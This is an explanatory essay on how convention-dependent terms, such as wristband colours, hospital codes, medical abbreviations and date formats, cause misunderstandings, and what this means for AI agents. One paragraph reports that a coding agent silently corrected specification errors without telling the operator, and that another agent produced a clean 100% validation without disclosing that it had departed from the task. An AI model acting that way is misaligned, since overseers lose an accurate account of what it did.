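# How AI agents should resolve instructions whose meaning depends on local conventions

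## What makes the meaning of an instruction depend on a local convention?

Many of the signs people use in instructions have no fixed meaning. An abbreviation, unit, date format or label colour means whatever a particular hospital, firm or country has settled on, and another may have settled on something else. People who stay in one place seldom notice this, but it causes problems when an instruction passes from one place to another. AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision, now face these problems too.

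The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory's *Use of Color-Coded Patient Wristbands Creates Unnecessary Risk* (2005) describes how clinicians nearly failed to rescue a patient whose heart and breathing had stopped. The patient had a yellow wristband, which in that hospital meant "do not resuscitate" (DNR). The nurse who had put the band on also worked in a nearby hospital, where yellow meant "restricted extremity", meaning that staff should not draw blood from that arm or put a drip in it. Another clinician caught the mistake, and the staff resuscitated the patient.

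The state's reporting system then surveyed the patient safety officers of every hospital and outpatient surgery centre in Pennsylvania. Officers at 139 facilities, a third of the total, answered. Of these facilities, 78% used wristbands for clinical information, and nearly all of those used colour on at least some bands. Blue was the most common colour for DNR, used by 11 of the 21 facilities that had a DNR band. Elsewhere, the meanings of blue included a fall risk, a pacemaker, a latex or tape allergy, diabetes, and an instruction not to draw blood from that arm. Pink showed blood type at one facility and marked patients who must not receive blood products at another. A table in the printed edition of the Patient Safety Advisory matches nine colours with 22 messages.

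The percentages are rough because two thirds of the facilities did not respond. But a few conflicting meanings among hospitals that share staff are enough to cause the error, and hospitals outside Pennsylvania had the same conflict. Ohio's hospital association found 19 wristband colours with 28 meanings, according to Relias Media's *Initiative sparked by close call with DNR wristband*. The Hospitalist reported on a national survey of academic medical centres in which 17 of the 69 that replied marked DNR with wristbands, in eight colours.

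### Several equally good solutions

Yellow works as well as purple for a DNR band, as long as the person who applies the band and the person who reads it use the same scheme. Game theorists call this a coordination problem, a situation in which people need to fit their actions to one another's and more than one way of doing so would work. David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) bases the best-known account of convention on such problems. Its examples include drivers choosing a side of the road, and two people whose phone call drops, one of whom must ring back while the other waits. Each example has at least two equilibria, combinations of actions in which no one could do better by changing only their own action.

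David Lewis's definition of a convention, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), concerns a population that repeatedly meets the same situation. A regularity R in its behaviour is a convention when everyone conforms to R, everyone expects the others to, everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible outcomes, and everyone wants full conformity to R if all but one conform. There must also be an alternative, R′, incompatible with R, that everyone would have wanted kept in the same way if the others had been keeping to it. This condition makes the convention arbitrary. All of this has to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. For signs, a convention is therefore a regular way of using a sign that a community keeps to because the others do, when another way would have worked as well. W.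 V. Quine's foreword to Lewis's book gives the example of a red light, which could have meant "go".

Lepore and Stone's *David Lewis on Convention* applies this to signals with the story of Paul Revere, in which a sexton hangs one lantern in a church belfry if the British are coming by land and two if by sea. The opposite code would have worked too, so a table of the sexton's and Revere's choices has two squares where Revere understands the signal correctly. Wristbands give the same kind of table. Suppose each hospital needs one band for DNR and one for a restricted extremity, and has yellow and purple available. (The advisory records only what yellow meant; the meanings of purple are assumed.) The numbers are the payoffs to the person applying the band and the person reading it.

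| | Reader takes yellow as DNR, purple as restricted extremity | Reader takes yellow as restricted extremity, purple as DNR |
|---|---|---|
| **Nurse uses yellow for DNR, purple for restricted extremity** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Nurse uses yellow for restricted extremity, purple for DNR** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Hospital A is where the arrest happened, and hospital B is its neighbour. A's convention is the top left square and B's is the bottom right, and the two are equally good. The near miss falls in the bottom left square, because the nurse applied the band by B's scheme and the staff read it by A's. The colour yellow doesn't show which scheme the nurse had in mind. Printed words could have shown it, but only 48% of the facilities with such bands had text on all of them, and of the 21 with a DNR band, only four put any text or symbol on it.

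The case also shows that reading a sign by the convention of the place where it appears can give the wrong meaning. The nurse meant the sign as it is used at B, so staff at A who read it by A's convention would have let the patient die.

Lewis's account explains why such differences last. Nobody in A or B gains by switching alone, so the difficulty falls on whoever moves between them. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory's *Do Community Wristbands Present a Patient Safety Risk?* (2009) mentions patients who arrive wearing another facility's bands and clinicians who work in several facilities. It also mentions hospitals where staff kept using leftover bands after the colours changed, so two conventions were in use in one building. The Advisory reported that even the effort to standardise left one regional group using blue for DNR and another using purple.

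Tyler Burge disputed part of the definition in 1975, arguing that people can follow a convention without knowing that any alternative exists. His example is an isolated society whose members believe, as a matter of religion, that theirs is the only possible language. A nurse who has only ever worked in one hospital may likewise not know that yellow could mean anything else, so you cannot expect that nurse to check for the ambiguity.

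Other critics, including Cailin O'Connor, hold that arbitrariness comes in degrees, because some solutions were more likely to emerge than others. The Pennsylvania figures fit this view. Of the facilities with a band for blood type, 92% used red, while green, the most common colour for fall risk, reached only 31%, presumably because red suggests blood and no colour suggests falling. A stranger's guess will therefore be good for some signs and nearly worthless for others. A community with its own conventions can also be very small. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) argues that a single person can have conventions, and somebody's private labels for their own files would seem to qualify.

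### Kinds of convention-dependent term

A convention-dependent term is a word, abbreviation, unit, format or code that different communities have given different meanings. Its readings are the meanings it could have in a given instruction. Most cases fall into one of five kinds.

| Kind | Instruction | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbreviation | "Order PT for bed 4" | Physical therapy (rehabilitation) | Prothrombin time, a clotting test (laboratory) |
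| Unit | "Add 50 gallons" | 189 litres (United States) | 227 litres (Britain) |
| Date or number format | "Cancel the booking for 03/04/2027" | 4 March (United States) | 3 April (Britain) |
| Code | "Code 99" | Fire (one hospital) | Adult medical emergency (another hospital) |
| Ordinary word with a trade meaning | "Report turnover for the Leeds branch" | Sales revenue (accounts) | Rate at which staff leave (personnel) |

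Susan Wallace, an analyst at Pennsylvania's patient safety authority, gave the "code 99" example to the radio station WESA. In *Standardized Emergency Codes May Minimize "Code Confusion"*, Wallace and Finley (2015) had found 80 emergency codes in the state's facilities, with 154 combinations of term and meaning. Depending on the facility, "code green" meant a patient in need of a rapid response, a combative person, a missing patient, a stroke, a fall, or "all clear".

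Some of these signs sometimes show which convention they follow, though an amount in gallons never does. A date such as 03/25/2027 has only one possible reading, because there is no twenty-fifth month. Day and month can be confused only when the day is 12 or lower, which is true of 144 dates a year. On 12 of those the two numbers are the same, so 132 dates are ambiguous, a little over a third of the year.

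Trade words are probably the hardest to spot, since they do not look technical. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a test of AI agents on accounting work, has an error category for agents that choose the wrong meaning of a technical term or treat similar terms as interchangeable. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, points out that two organisations can attach different meanings to a field labelled "deadline" or "authorised" even when they exchange data in an agreed layout, a problem it calls semantic divergence.

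### Vague, incomplete and illegible instructions

Instructions can be unclear in other ways, which need different remedies. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, groups vague words such as "soon" with jargon that has no shared definition, but the difference matters to somebody who has to act on the instruction. Learning which office the sender works in is usually enough to interpret "PT". It does not help with "soon", which has no exact boundary even among people in one office.

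Missing information is a separate problem. Wallace and Finley describe a case from 1999, when a man with a gun entered the West Anaheim Medical Center in California and the hospital announced its code for a violent or combative person. Several employees went to the scene, as the protocol required, without knowing that the man was armed, and he killed three of them. They had understood the code correctly, but it couldn't convey that there was a gun.

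Illegible writing is a failure of perception that a cleaner copy can fix, but a cleaner copy of "03/04/2027" would not show whether the date is March 4 or April 3. Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication makes this difference precise. If X is the message sent and Y is the signal received, then H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once the receiver has Y. It is zero when the receiver can reconstruct the message perfectly. Abbaschian observes that two people can receive the same signal accurately and still give it different meanings. If M is the meaning the sender intended and M̂ is the meaning the reader reconstructed, then M ≠ M̂ is possible even when H(X | Y) = 0. Shannon's theory assumes that the sender and receiver share a known, fixed code, which the nurse and the staff at hospital A lacked.

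### Why nobody notices

A reader can see a smudge, and can often tell that an instruction lacks an address or an hour, but nothing marks a term as convention-dependent. The message is clear to the sender under the sender's convention, and clear to the reader under the default reading, which is the one a person adopts when nothing in the context points to another. The two differ only in what each assumes the other to know (linguists call this common ground), and neither can inspect the other's assumptions. Reid and colleagues call miscommunication between organisations a silent failure because each agent acts on its own interpretation. Afterwards both sides can insist that their agent behaved correctly, since each is right under its own convention.

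The size of an error is a poor guide to its danger. Abbaschian distinguishes how far two meanings diverge from how easily the parties can discover and correct the divergence, and notes that a large gap may be easier to catch because it produces visible inconsistencies. For example, an American reads "1.250" as one and a quarter, while a German reads it as one thousand two hundred and fifty. Someone would probably question a delivery a thousand times too big. But if a supplier measured in imperial gallons instead of US gallons, the extra fifth in the tank could pass for a normal amount.

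Silent failures are also hard to count, because the evidence consists mostly of misunderstandings that someone noticed. Wallace and Finley searched nine and a half years of Pennsylvania reports and found 12 instances of confusion over emergency codes, none with reported harm. At least one looks like a slip, in which staff called "code red" and immediately corrected it to "code blue". The evidence establishes that hospitals use conflicting signs and that people sometimes act on the wrong reading, but it is not enough to estimate how often they do so undetected.

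### When the reader is an AI agent

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text, including answers to questions and responses to instructions. Reid and colleagues use "AI agent" to mean a language model combined with software that lets it work in a loop. The agent plans a step, acts using its available tools, observes the outcome and repeats the process. How it interprets an instruction in the first round can affect every later round.

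A specification failure occurs when an agent follows its own interpretation of an instruction and the sender meant something else. Skill at the task does not prevent this, since a capable agent that misunderstands the date will efficiently cancel the wrong day's booking. Reid and colleagues add that AI systems are prone to interpret tasks in ways a human employee never would, especially when the instruction rests on unstated assumptions.

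Misread requests are common among coding agents' failures. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) drew on 20,574 real sessions between software developers and coding agents and confirmed 16,118 episodes of misalignment. In 27% of those episodes, the agent had acted on a wrong interpretation of the request. This figure covers misreadings of every kind, with no separate figure for local conventions. It is also a share of episodes that had already gone wrong, not of all requests.

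Agents also may not report their assumptions. *Agentic AI for Gravitational Wave Data Analysis* (2026) compared two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, on the same written specification. The specification contained three mistakes, including a file index that was off by one, as happens when one party counts from zero and the other from one. Both agents handled the mistakes. Codex reported them, which gave the human operator a chance to correct the specification, while Claude Code fixed them silently and left the specification wrong for the next run. In a later run, an ambiguous instruction led one agent to produce a clean validation with 100% efficiency, without mentioning the change, when the task was to probe signals near the detection threshold.

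An agent that meets a convention-dependent term can infer its meaning from context and act on it, ask the sender or someone else with the authority to clarify it, hold the instruction, or refuse it. Holding an instruction means suspending it until someone has settled its meaning, while doing whatever is safe under every reading. Refusing means openly declining the instruction and leaving the sender to issue a new one. In an example of holding from the 2005 advisory, a surgical team discovered in its final check that a patient wearing a band that meant "cleared for surgery" had not consented to anaesthesia, and the team delayed the procedure until it had resolved the discrepancy.

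Whether someone can act safely without knowing the local convention depends on the task. A yellow wristband might mean "do not use this arm" or "do not resuscitate", depending on the hospital. A nurse who needs a blood sample and doesn't know the local meaning can use the other arm, which is right under both readings, and check the chart afterwards. But a team responding to a cardiac arrest must either start resuscitation or not, and each choice is wrong under one of the readings.

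## What do medication-error studies show about ambiguous abbreviations?

American hospitals that report a medication error to a national database can list "abbreviation" as the cause, so these databases hold thousands of errors attributed to abbreviations. In most of these cases, a reader mistook some letters for others. That is a different problem from letters with two meanings, so the cases need to be sorted before anyone applies them to AI agents.

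In 2007, Luigi Brunetti, John Santell and Rodney Hicks published a count of medication errors attributed to abbreviations, which researchers still cite. They used MEDMARX, a reporting programme run by the United States Pharmacopeia, which sets standards for medicines. MEDMARX received reports of 643,151 medication errors from 682 facilities between 2004 and 2006, and the reporters gave abbreviations as a cause of 29,974 (4.7%). The researchers searched these records by keyword and read the ones that the search could not sort. They discarded 11,821 records (39.4%) that lacked enough detail to identify the abbreviation and analysed the remaining 18,153.

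The 4.7% is the share of reported medication errors in which somebody thought an abbreviation played a part, whether or not anyone misinterpreted it. People often overstate the figure. *No BLT* (Harshe, Soistmann and Goodman, 2026), a review of acronyms in medical records, for example, cites it as the share of medical errors that came from misinterpreting abbreviations.

### How much harm the reports record

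Brunetti and colleagues graded each report on an A-to-I scale maintained by NCC MERP (2022), a council of American organisations that work on medication errors.

| Category | Meaning | Share of the 18,153 reports |
|---|---|---|
| A | Circumstances that could cause an error | 28.0% |
| B | An error that did not reach the patient | 67.2% |
| C | An error that reached the patient and did no harm | 3.8% |
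| D | An error that reached the patient, who needed monitoring or treatment to rule out harm | about 0.7% |
| E to I | An error that harmed the patient, from temporary harm (E) to a possible part in the patient's death (I) | 0.3% |

Categories A and B make up about 95% of the reports, and no error in them reached a patient. Category A reports do not count as errors. They would include a case where a pharmacist noticed a risky abbreviation in an order but read it correctly.

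The 0.3% comes to 54 reports of harm. The figure is low largely because people caught most of the errors before they reached a patient. Only about 870 errors did reach one, and roughly one in sixteen of those caused harm.

Most of the errors began with the person writing the order. Excluding category A, 81% arose during prescribing, 14% during transcribing and 2.9% during dispensing. Doctors made 78.5% of the errors, nurses 15.1% and pharmacists 4.2%. Brunetti and colleagues acknowledge that prescribing errors may be less dangerous because hospitals design the later steps to catch them, but they would still prefer to remove the cause.

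### Misread shapes and double meanings

These totals include both misread characters and abbreviations whose meaning depends on convention. The U in "10U" of insulin can look like a zero, so the dose is read as 100 units. Even when written clearly, MS can stand for morphine sulfate, a strong painkiller, or magnesium sulfate, a mineral salt that doctors use for quite different conditions.

The nine groups below cover 90% of the reports that Brunetti and colleagues analysed.

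| Abbreviation | Reports | Share | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| QD (once a day) | 7,827 | 43.1% | Looks like QID, four times a day |
| U (units) | 2,378 | 13.1% | Looks like 0 or 4 |
| cc (cubic centimetres, the same as mL) | 2,281 | 12.6% | Looks like U |
| MS, MSO4 (morphine sulfate) | 1,768 | 9.7% | MS also means magnesium sulfate |
| "X.0 mg" or ".X mg" | 666 | 3.7% | Reader misses the decimal point |
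| HS (at bedtime) | 541 | 3.0% | Also means half-strength |
| MgSO4, Mag, Mg (magnesium sulfate) | 459 | 2.5% | Looks like MSO4 |
| "x 3 d" | 216 | 1.2% | Three days or three doses |
| d/c | 200 | 1.1% | Discharge or discontinue |

Four of these groups each have two established meanings: MS (1,768 reports), HS (541), "x 3 d" (216) and d/c (200). Together they account for 2,725 of the 18,153 reports, or 15%.

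That estimate depends on how one sorts the groups. Brunetti and colleagues counted MS together with MSO4, which has only one correct expansion. Leaving out that whole group lowers the share to 5%. Adding the magnesium abbreviations, the abbreviated and shortened drug names, and the abbreviations for left and right eye raises it to 19%. The count also doesn't separate reports in which somebody chose the wrong meaning from those in which the letters were hard to read. But under any of these groupings, at least four in five reports come from something other than a double meaning. QD, U, cc and the decimal errors alone make up 72% of reports.

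Misread shapes also caused most of the recorded harm. The abbreviation "U" alone accounts for 30 of the 54 reports of harm.

The official lists of dangerous abbreviations also mix ambiguous abbreviations with other error-prone notation. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has a short "Do Not Use" list that hospitals must adopt. It bans U, IU (international units), QD, QOD (every other day), MS, MSO4 and MgSO4, as well as trailing zeros ("1.0 mg") and missing leading zeros (".5 mg"). MS is the only item on the list with two established meanings.

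The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a non-profit body, publishes a much longer list. The current version, from ISMP (2024), has roughly 80 entries, and a dagger marks those that matter mostly in handwriting. About 15 have the dagger, so in ISMP's judgement most of the list is still dangerous in type. Many of the others have double meanings:

| Sign | Intended meaning | Other reading |
|---|---|---|
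| M | Million | Thousand (from the Roman numeral) |
| OD | Once daily | Right eye |
| PCA | Procainamide, a heart drug | Patient-controlled analgesia (pain relief) |
| T3 | Tylenol with codeine No. 3 | Liothyronine, a thyroid hormone |
| SSRI | Sliding scale regular insulin | A class of antidepressant |
| NoAC | Novel oral anticoagulant | No anticoagulant |

Misreading NoAC reverses the instruction. ISMP's advice can also depend on place. To make large doses easier to read, it recommends commas, as in "100,000 units", but only in the United States, because some other countries use the comma as a decimal point.

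### Four orders that went wrong

Brunetti and colleagues describe a 62-year-old patient on haemodialysis (HD), in which a machine does the work of failed kidneys. A doctor ordered the drug acyclovir "with HD" for the patient's viral infection. Somebody mistook HD for TID, which means three times a day. Patients on dialysis should receive a reduced dose once a day, after the session. This patient received three doses a day for two days, became delirious and died.

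A handwritten H can easily look like a T followed by an I, so the mistake probably came from misreading the handwriting. But the patient was on dialysis, which is usually abbreviated HD, and failed kidneys cannot clear three doses a day. Checking the order against the patient's condition could therefore have caught the mistake, whatever its cause.

In another case, a doctor prescribed the opioid hydromorphone at "2 µg/mL", meaning micrograms. The pharmacist entered 500 mg in 250 mL, which is 2 milligrams per millilitre and a thousand times too strong, and labelled the preparation with that concentration. The label didn't include the µ, so nobody reading it would have seen the ambiguous symbol. A nurse gave the drug, and the patient needed a ventilator and chest compressions.

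The third patient, a 53-year-old man with chest pain, received an "MDX/GI cocktail", a mixture for stomach trouble. Nobody misread the name, and the pharmacy made the usual recipe. Neither the doctor nor the nurses knew that it contained lidocaine, to which the patient had a documented allergy. He struggled to breathe until the staff gave him epinephrine. ISMP advises against such invented names ("magic mouthwash" and "pink lady" are others) unless the contents are standard and staff can easily look them up. Asking the doctor which mixture was meant might not have helped, because even the doctor did not fully know what was in it.

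The fourth case comes from the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority's *Abbreviations* (2005). A prescriber wrote "MgSo4 2g" to order 2 grams of magnesium sulfate for a 45-year-old woman. A clerk and a nurse read it as 2 milligrams of morphine sulfate, which seemed reasonable because the woman was in pain, and she received the morphine.

In this case the context made the wrong reading more convincing. The dose should have made the two readers doubt it, because 2 grams of morphine would be enormous, but they also changed the grams to milligrams. Once people have settled on a reading, they may adjust the rest of the message to fit it.

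### What the reports leave out

The MEDMARX reports come only from hospitals that chose to subscribe and, like Pennsylvania's reports of confusion over emergency codes, cover only what somebody noticed and thought worth writing up. For *Interpretation and Misinterpretation of Medical Abbreviations Found in Patient Medical Records*, Jayatilake and Oyibo (2023) questioned staff at an English hospital and heard of several minor errors that were caused by abbreviations but never officially reported.

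The reports also don't count the abbreviations that people read correctly, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate. *Danger in discharge summaries* (Coghlan, Turner and Coverdale, 2022) gives some idea of the missing number. It found 16,327 uses of abbreviations in the 802 discharge summaries that a regional health service in Queensland, Australia, produced in one week of 2017. By comparison, MEDMARX facilities each attributed an average of about 15 errors a year to abbreviations. Either staff read nearly all abbreviations correctly or they report very few of their misreadings, and we can't tell which from the database.

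The banned list itself probably affects which errors get reported. Before the Joint Commission made abbreviations a national safety goal, they accounted for 1% of reported medication errors. From 2003 to 2006, they averaged 4.5%. Doctors are unlikely to have become so much worse at abbreviating so quickly, and Brunetti and colleagues attribute the rise to greater awareness. They also warn that reporters may look mainly for items on the list, which would move QD, U and MS up the ranking.

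The results probably underrepresent local shorthand the most. The keyword search used terms from the banned list and earlier publications, and records in which the reporter didn't spell out the abbreviation were among the 39.4% discarded. Shorthand used on only one ward was therefore less likely than QD to appear in the results, even though it is the kind most likely to mislead an outsider.

### The same letters in front of different readers

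Comprehension tests fill part of the gap because researchers can count right answers as well as wrong ones. In these tests, they take abbreviations from real notes and ask people what the abbreviations mean.

In one such test, reported in *General practitioner understanding of abbreviations used in hospital discharge letters*, Chemali, Hibbert and Sheen (2015) reviewed 200 electronic letters from a Sydney hospital and found 321 different abbreviations. They posted the 15 most common and five others of clinical importance to all 240 general practitioners listed in the area, with each abbreviation in a phrase from a real letter. Of the 240, 132 replied.

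The doctors were qualified and read typed text with a phrase of context. At least 97% of them correctly read each of ten abbreviations, such as BP for blood pressure and ECG for electrocardiogram, but the other ten had error rates from 14% to 47%. SNT, which hospital doctors write when they find an abdomen soft and non-tender, had the highest error rate. A third of the GPs got TTE (an ultrasound scan of the heart) wrong, and nearly a third got NKDA ("no known drug allergies") wrong.

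Coghlan and colleagues ran a similar test in Queensland with 254 GPs and 62 junior hospital doctors. None of the 20 abbreviations meant the same thing to every respondent. The two groups failed to offer an interpretation at similar rates (17.9% of cases for GPs and 15.2% for junior doctors), but the GPs produced a median of nine different interpretations per abbreviation, against three for the junior doctors. Part of that gap must come from the sample sizes, since four times as many people will produce more different answers. Still, it fits the idea that the hospital doctors shared a convention that the GPs didn't know and had to guess.

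The GPs who left an answer blank are the safer group. They know they do not understand the abbreviation and can ring the hospital, whereas a doctor who is confident in a wrong answer has no reason to call.

Hospital staff have the same trouble with other departments' shorthand. In a 2011 study by Sinha and colleagues, members of a hospital team correctly interpreted 43% of the abbreviations from surgical patients' notes. Harshe and colleagues report that first-year doctors in that study scored 57%, nurses 30% and dietitians 21%. In an audit at a hospital in Birmingham, England, paediatricians recognised 56% to 94% of the abbreviations in children's notes, while other staff recognised 31% to 63%, according to Hospital Pharmacy Europe's *Warning over risk of medical abbreviations*.

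The lowest average score, 24.3%, comes from ear, nose and throat medicine. In *Bridging Communication Gaps to Enhance Patient Safety*, Talha, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested 45 people at another English hospital on 82 of the specialty's abbreviations. The participants included nurses, junior doctors, physiotherapists and secretaries, but not the department's own senior doctors. The test asked only for the full form of each abbreviation and counted blanks as wrong, so the average would have been higher with some context.

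Experience does not seem to help much. In *The understanding of medical abbreviations across different medical departments*, Sherriff, Ally and colleagues (2017) tested doctors from five departments of a South African hospital on 35 abbreviations. Interns averaged 63.2% and specialists 57.2%. First-year doctors also scored highest in the 2011 study, and trainees narrowly beat consultants in the survey by Jayatilake and Oyibo. Junior doctors rotate between departments and write many of the notes, so they probably meet more conventions than a consultant who has spent years in one specialty. Sherriff and colleagues also found that doctors understood only 29.1% of the oncology abbreviations, compared with 74.4% of those from internal medicine.

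Jayatilake and Oyibo's survey shows most clearly what people assume when they see abbreviations without context. The researchers gave 46 doctors and nurses 15 minutes to write out the meanings of 20 abbreviations, having asked the staff who wrote them what they meant. The average score was 6.4 out of 20. Only four abbreviations were understood as intended by more than half of the volunteers, and 15 drew at least one completely different meaning.

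The researchers deliberately made the test hard by choosing abbreviations that at least one of them didn't know, so the 32% average can't be generalized to all hospital shorthand. The wrong answers are more informative than the score. For LBP, 26 of the 46 wrote "lying blood pressure" and another eight wrote "low blood pressure", but the writer of the notes meant "lower back pain". For OM, 22 wrote "once in the morning", but the writer meant osteomyelitis, a bone infection. Nobody gave the intended meaning of AP, "abdominal pain", and 16 thought it meant the direction of an X-ray.

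Most of these readers therefore shared the same wrong default reading of LBP, so asking a colleague would often have confirmed the mistake. The survey probably overstates how often staff misread abbreviations on the ward, because a sentence about how long the patient had suffered from LBP would have corrected most of these readers.

Context helps more when an abbreviation's possible meanings are less alike. Walsh and Gurwitz (2008) mention BPD in *Medical abbreviations*, a commentary on the Birmingham audit. BPD can mean bronchopulmonary dysplasia (a lung disease of premature babies) or borderline personality disorder, and the patient's age will usually show which is meant. Age won't help with TOF, an example from the audit, which can mean tetralogy of Fallot (a heart defect) or tracheo-oesophageal fistula (an abnormal link between the windpipe and the gullet), because babies can be born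 with either condition.

A list of approved abbreviations settles what an abbreviation means only where people use that list. Harshe and colleagues found AA on the approved lists of two American hospitals, but it stands for Alcoholics Anonymous at the one in Florida and acute appendectomy at the one in Idaho.

No list will cover every abbreviation people write, either. Nearly half of the 321 abbreviations in the Sydney letters appeared only once. In *Auto-expansion software prompting reduces abbreviation use in electronic hospital discharge letters*, Toomath and Hibbert (2025) audited another 200 letters from the same hospital, written in 2019. They found 350 different abbreviations, 49% of which appeared only once, and suspect that individual doctors made up many of the rare ones.

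These tests show that competent people from neighbouring communities often assign different meanings to the same clearly printed letters, but none of them measured harm. A wrong answer on a questionnaire doesn't mean that a patient would have received the wrong treatment, and Walsh and Gurwitz pointed out in 2008 that there was no evidence linking many of the abbreviations to patient injuries.

### What carries over to AI agents

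An agent usually receives its instructions as typed text, so it will rarely mistake a U for a zero. This removes the problem behind most of the MEDMARX reports and most of the recorded harm, which makes the 4.7% a poor estimate of how often agents will misunderstand abbreviations. Misread handwriting can still reach an agent through a scanned form or through a person who misread the order before typing it. If an agent had received the hydromorphone order after the pharmacist entered it, it would have seen a clearly typed "500 mg in 250 mL".

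The problem of double meanings does carry over to AI agents, because an abbreviation can be ambiguous even when it is perfectly legible. Harshe and colleagues observe that electronic records have nearly eliminated handwritten notes, but acronyms are still used as much as ever. They also describe an error by an AI scribe, a program that listens to a consultation and writes the notes. The speaker said "Sciton BBL", meaning BroadBand Light, a skin treatment that uses a Sciton machine, but the scribe wrote "Sciton Brazilian Butt Lift". It transcribed the letters correctly but expanded them to a meaning they have elsewhere, even though the manufacturer's name was next to them. This single case doesn't show how often scribes make such mistakes.

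The comprehension scores apply less well to language models. Many of the GPs and nurses did not know an abbreviation, whereas the training data of a model trained on a large body of medical text probably includes both meanings of OM and BPD. The model is more likely to have trouble choosing between them, so the 26 people who wrote "lying blood pressure" are a closer parallel than the ones who left blanks. Broad training may not help at all with an abbreviation that one doctor invented and used in one letter.

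Mistaken readings can also last. Harshe and colleagues mention a patient whose records listed cerebral palsy as a diagnosis for four years because someone had misread "CP", which stood for cleft palate. An agent that expands an abbreviation and saves the result could cause a similar error, since the next reader will see a full diagnosis and no sign that it was originally abbreviated.

The low rate of harm is the finding that applies least to AI agents. In the hospitals that reported to MEDMARX, an order passed through several people before it reached a patient, including pharmacists whose job includes querying unclear orders. Sometimes the patient was the last person to check. In one of the Pennsylvania authority's cases, a doctor had misread "4U" of insulin as 44, and the patient had already received one overdose. When the nurse bringing the next dose announced 44 units, the patient replied,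 "44 units? I take 4 units!" If an agent can place an order or cancel a booking by itself, there may be nobody to catch a misreading before it takes effect.

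## How do people work out which convention a speaker is using?

The hospital staff who took LBP to mean "lying blood pressure" had only three letters to go on. At work, readers usually also know something about the writer, such as their hospital or profession, and use it to choose a reading. The best-known account of how they do this, by the psychologist Herbert Clark, relies on common ground, which is what the parties to an exchange know or assume, and take each other to know or assume.

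Suppose Dr Hughes, in Manchester, writes "latanoprost, one drop OD" for a glaucoma patient who is moving to Boston. British doctors often write OD for "once daily", but to an American doctor it usually means the right eye. Patients normally take latanoprost once a day, so Dr Miller, in Boston, can read the note as "one drop in the right eye" without noticing that the frequency is missing. If both eyes need treatment, the left eye would then go untreated.

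### A shared basis

Clark (1996), in *Common ground*, a chapter of the book *Using Language*, adopts a definition that goes back to David Lewis. It starts from a basis, b, which is a fact or event that people can use as evidence. A proposition p is common ground in a community C if and only if:

1. everyone in C has the information that b holds;
2. b indicates to everyone in C that all of them have this information;
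3. b indicates to everyone in C that p.

C can be as small as two people, as in Clark's example of a father and son looking at a conch shell on a beach. Both can see the scene, each can tell that the other sees it, and the scene includes a shell. In the doctors' case, p is the proposition that "OD" in Hughes's note means "once daily". The table compares Miller with Dr Shah, who works alongside Hughes in Manchester.

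| Requirement | Hughes writes to Shah | Hughes writes to Miller |
|---|---|---|
| Both have the basis | Both know that they work in the same British hospital | Both know from the letterhead that Hughes works in Britain |
| The basis indicates to each that the other has it | Yes, they see each other at work | Yes, Hughes knows that Miller will see the letterhead, and Miller knows that Hughes used it |
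| The basis indicates to both that OD means "once daily" | Yes, both use it that way every day | No, Miller doesn't know British abbreviations |

The letterhead makes it common ground that Hughes works in Britain, but it leaves open what Hughes means by OD.

Suppose instead that Miller once worked in Britain and knows both meanings. Miller may still not know which one Hughes intended, because Hughes knew the note was going to Boston and could have switched to the American meaning out of consideration. To choose between them, Miller has to know what Hughes assumed about American readers, so it is not enough for each doctor to know the convention privately.

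Some theorists instead define common ground as common knowledge, an endless series of statements such as "I know that you know that I know." Clark objects that nobody could hold such a series in mind. For four people, the first four levels alone contain 340 statements. With a shared basis, one piece of evidence is enough to establish common ground, so people don't need to work through the series.

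People can also be wrong about their common ground, because each person acts on their own belief about it. In Clark's beach example, the father might wrongly think they had both been looking at a snail shell. He would discover the mistake only when he mentioned "the snail shell" and his son asked which one he meant.

### Communities and their vocabularies

Clark divides common ground according to the evidence behind it. Communal common ground comes from belonging to the same community, such as a profession, a country or a firm's staff, while personal common ground comes from what particular people have seen, done or said together. If Hughes had told Miller by phone that the patient took one drop a day in both eyes, that call would give them personal common ground for interpreting the note, whatever the habits of their two countries.

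Personal common ground can build up quickly. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, had pairs of people refer to the same figures several times. One pair needed 54 words and six turns to identify a figure in the first round, 11 words in the third and four in the sixth. Those four words would probably have meant little to someone who missed the earlier rounds.

Strangers have to rely on communal common ground, which includes a community's word conventions, or what Clark calls its communal lexicon. Some words, such as the physicists' "pion", occur in only one lexicon, and an outsider who meets one at least knows that it is unfamiliar. But most common words belong to several lexicons. In everyday speech a "fruit" is sweet and edible, while for a botanist it is the ripened ovary of a seed-bearing plant, edible or not.

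Two botanists talking to each other therefore still have to establish which meaning of "fruit" they are using, because both also speak ordinary English. The same could happen in Manchester, where even Shah has two readings to consider if Hughes is an eye specialist, because eye specialists in many countries write OD for the right eye.

Smaller communities also belong to larger ones. When somebody from San Francisco meets somebody from Los Angeles, each can assume the other knows what Californians know, but nothing more local. Hughes and Miller can likewise assume only that they share the abbreviations doctors everywhere use, such as ECG.

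Clark distinguishes inside information about a community, the particular facts that members assume other members know, from outside information, the types of fact that outsiders assume members know. For example, a foreigner who meets Ann, a New Zealander, can assume that she knows the name of New Zealand's prime minister and the price of petrol there, even if the foreigner knows neither. Miller is in that position with the Manchester letterhead. Miller can reasonably assume that Hughes knows British abbreviations. That might make a careful reader suspicious of OD, but it doesn't reveal what OD means.

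### Recognising an insider

To work out which convention a speaker is using, people have to find out which communities the speaker belongs to, and they can go by dress, accent, location or choice of words. Clark describes a study in which a Harvard student named Kingsbury asked pedestrians in Boston the way to Jordan Marsh, a nearby department store. When he asked in a local accent, he got brief directions. When he added that he was from out of town, the directions were longer and mentioned more landmarks. They were just as long when he put on a rural Missouri accent and didn't say where he was from.

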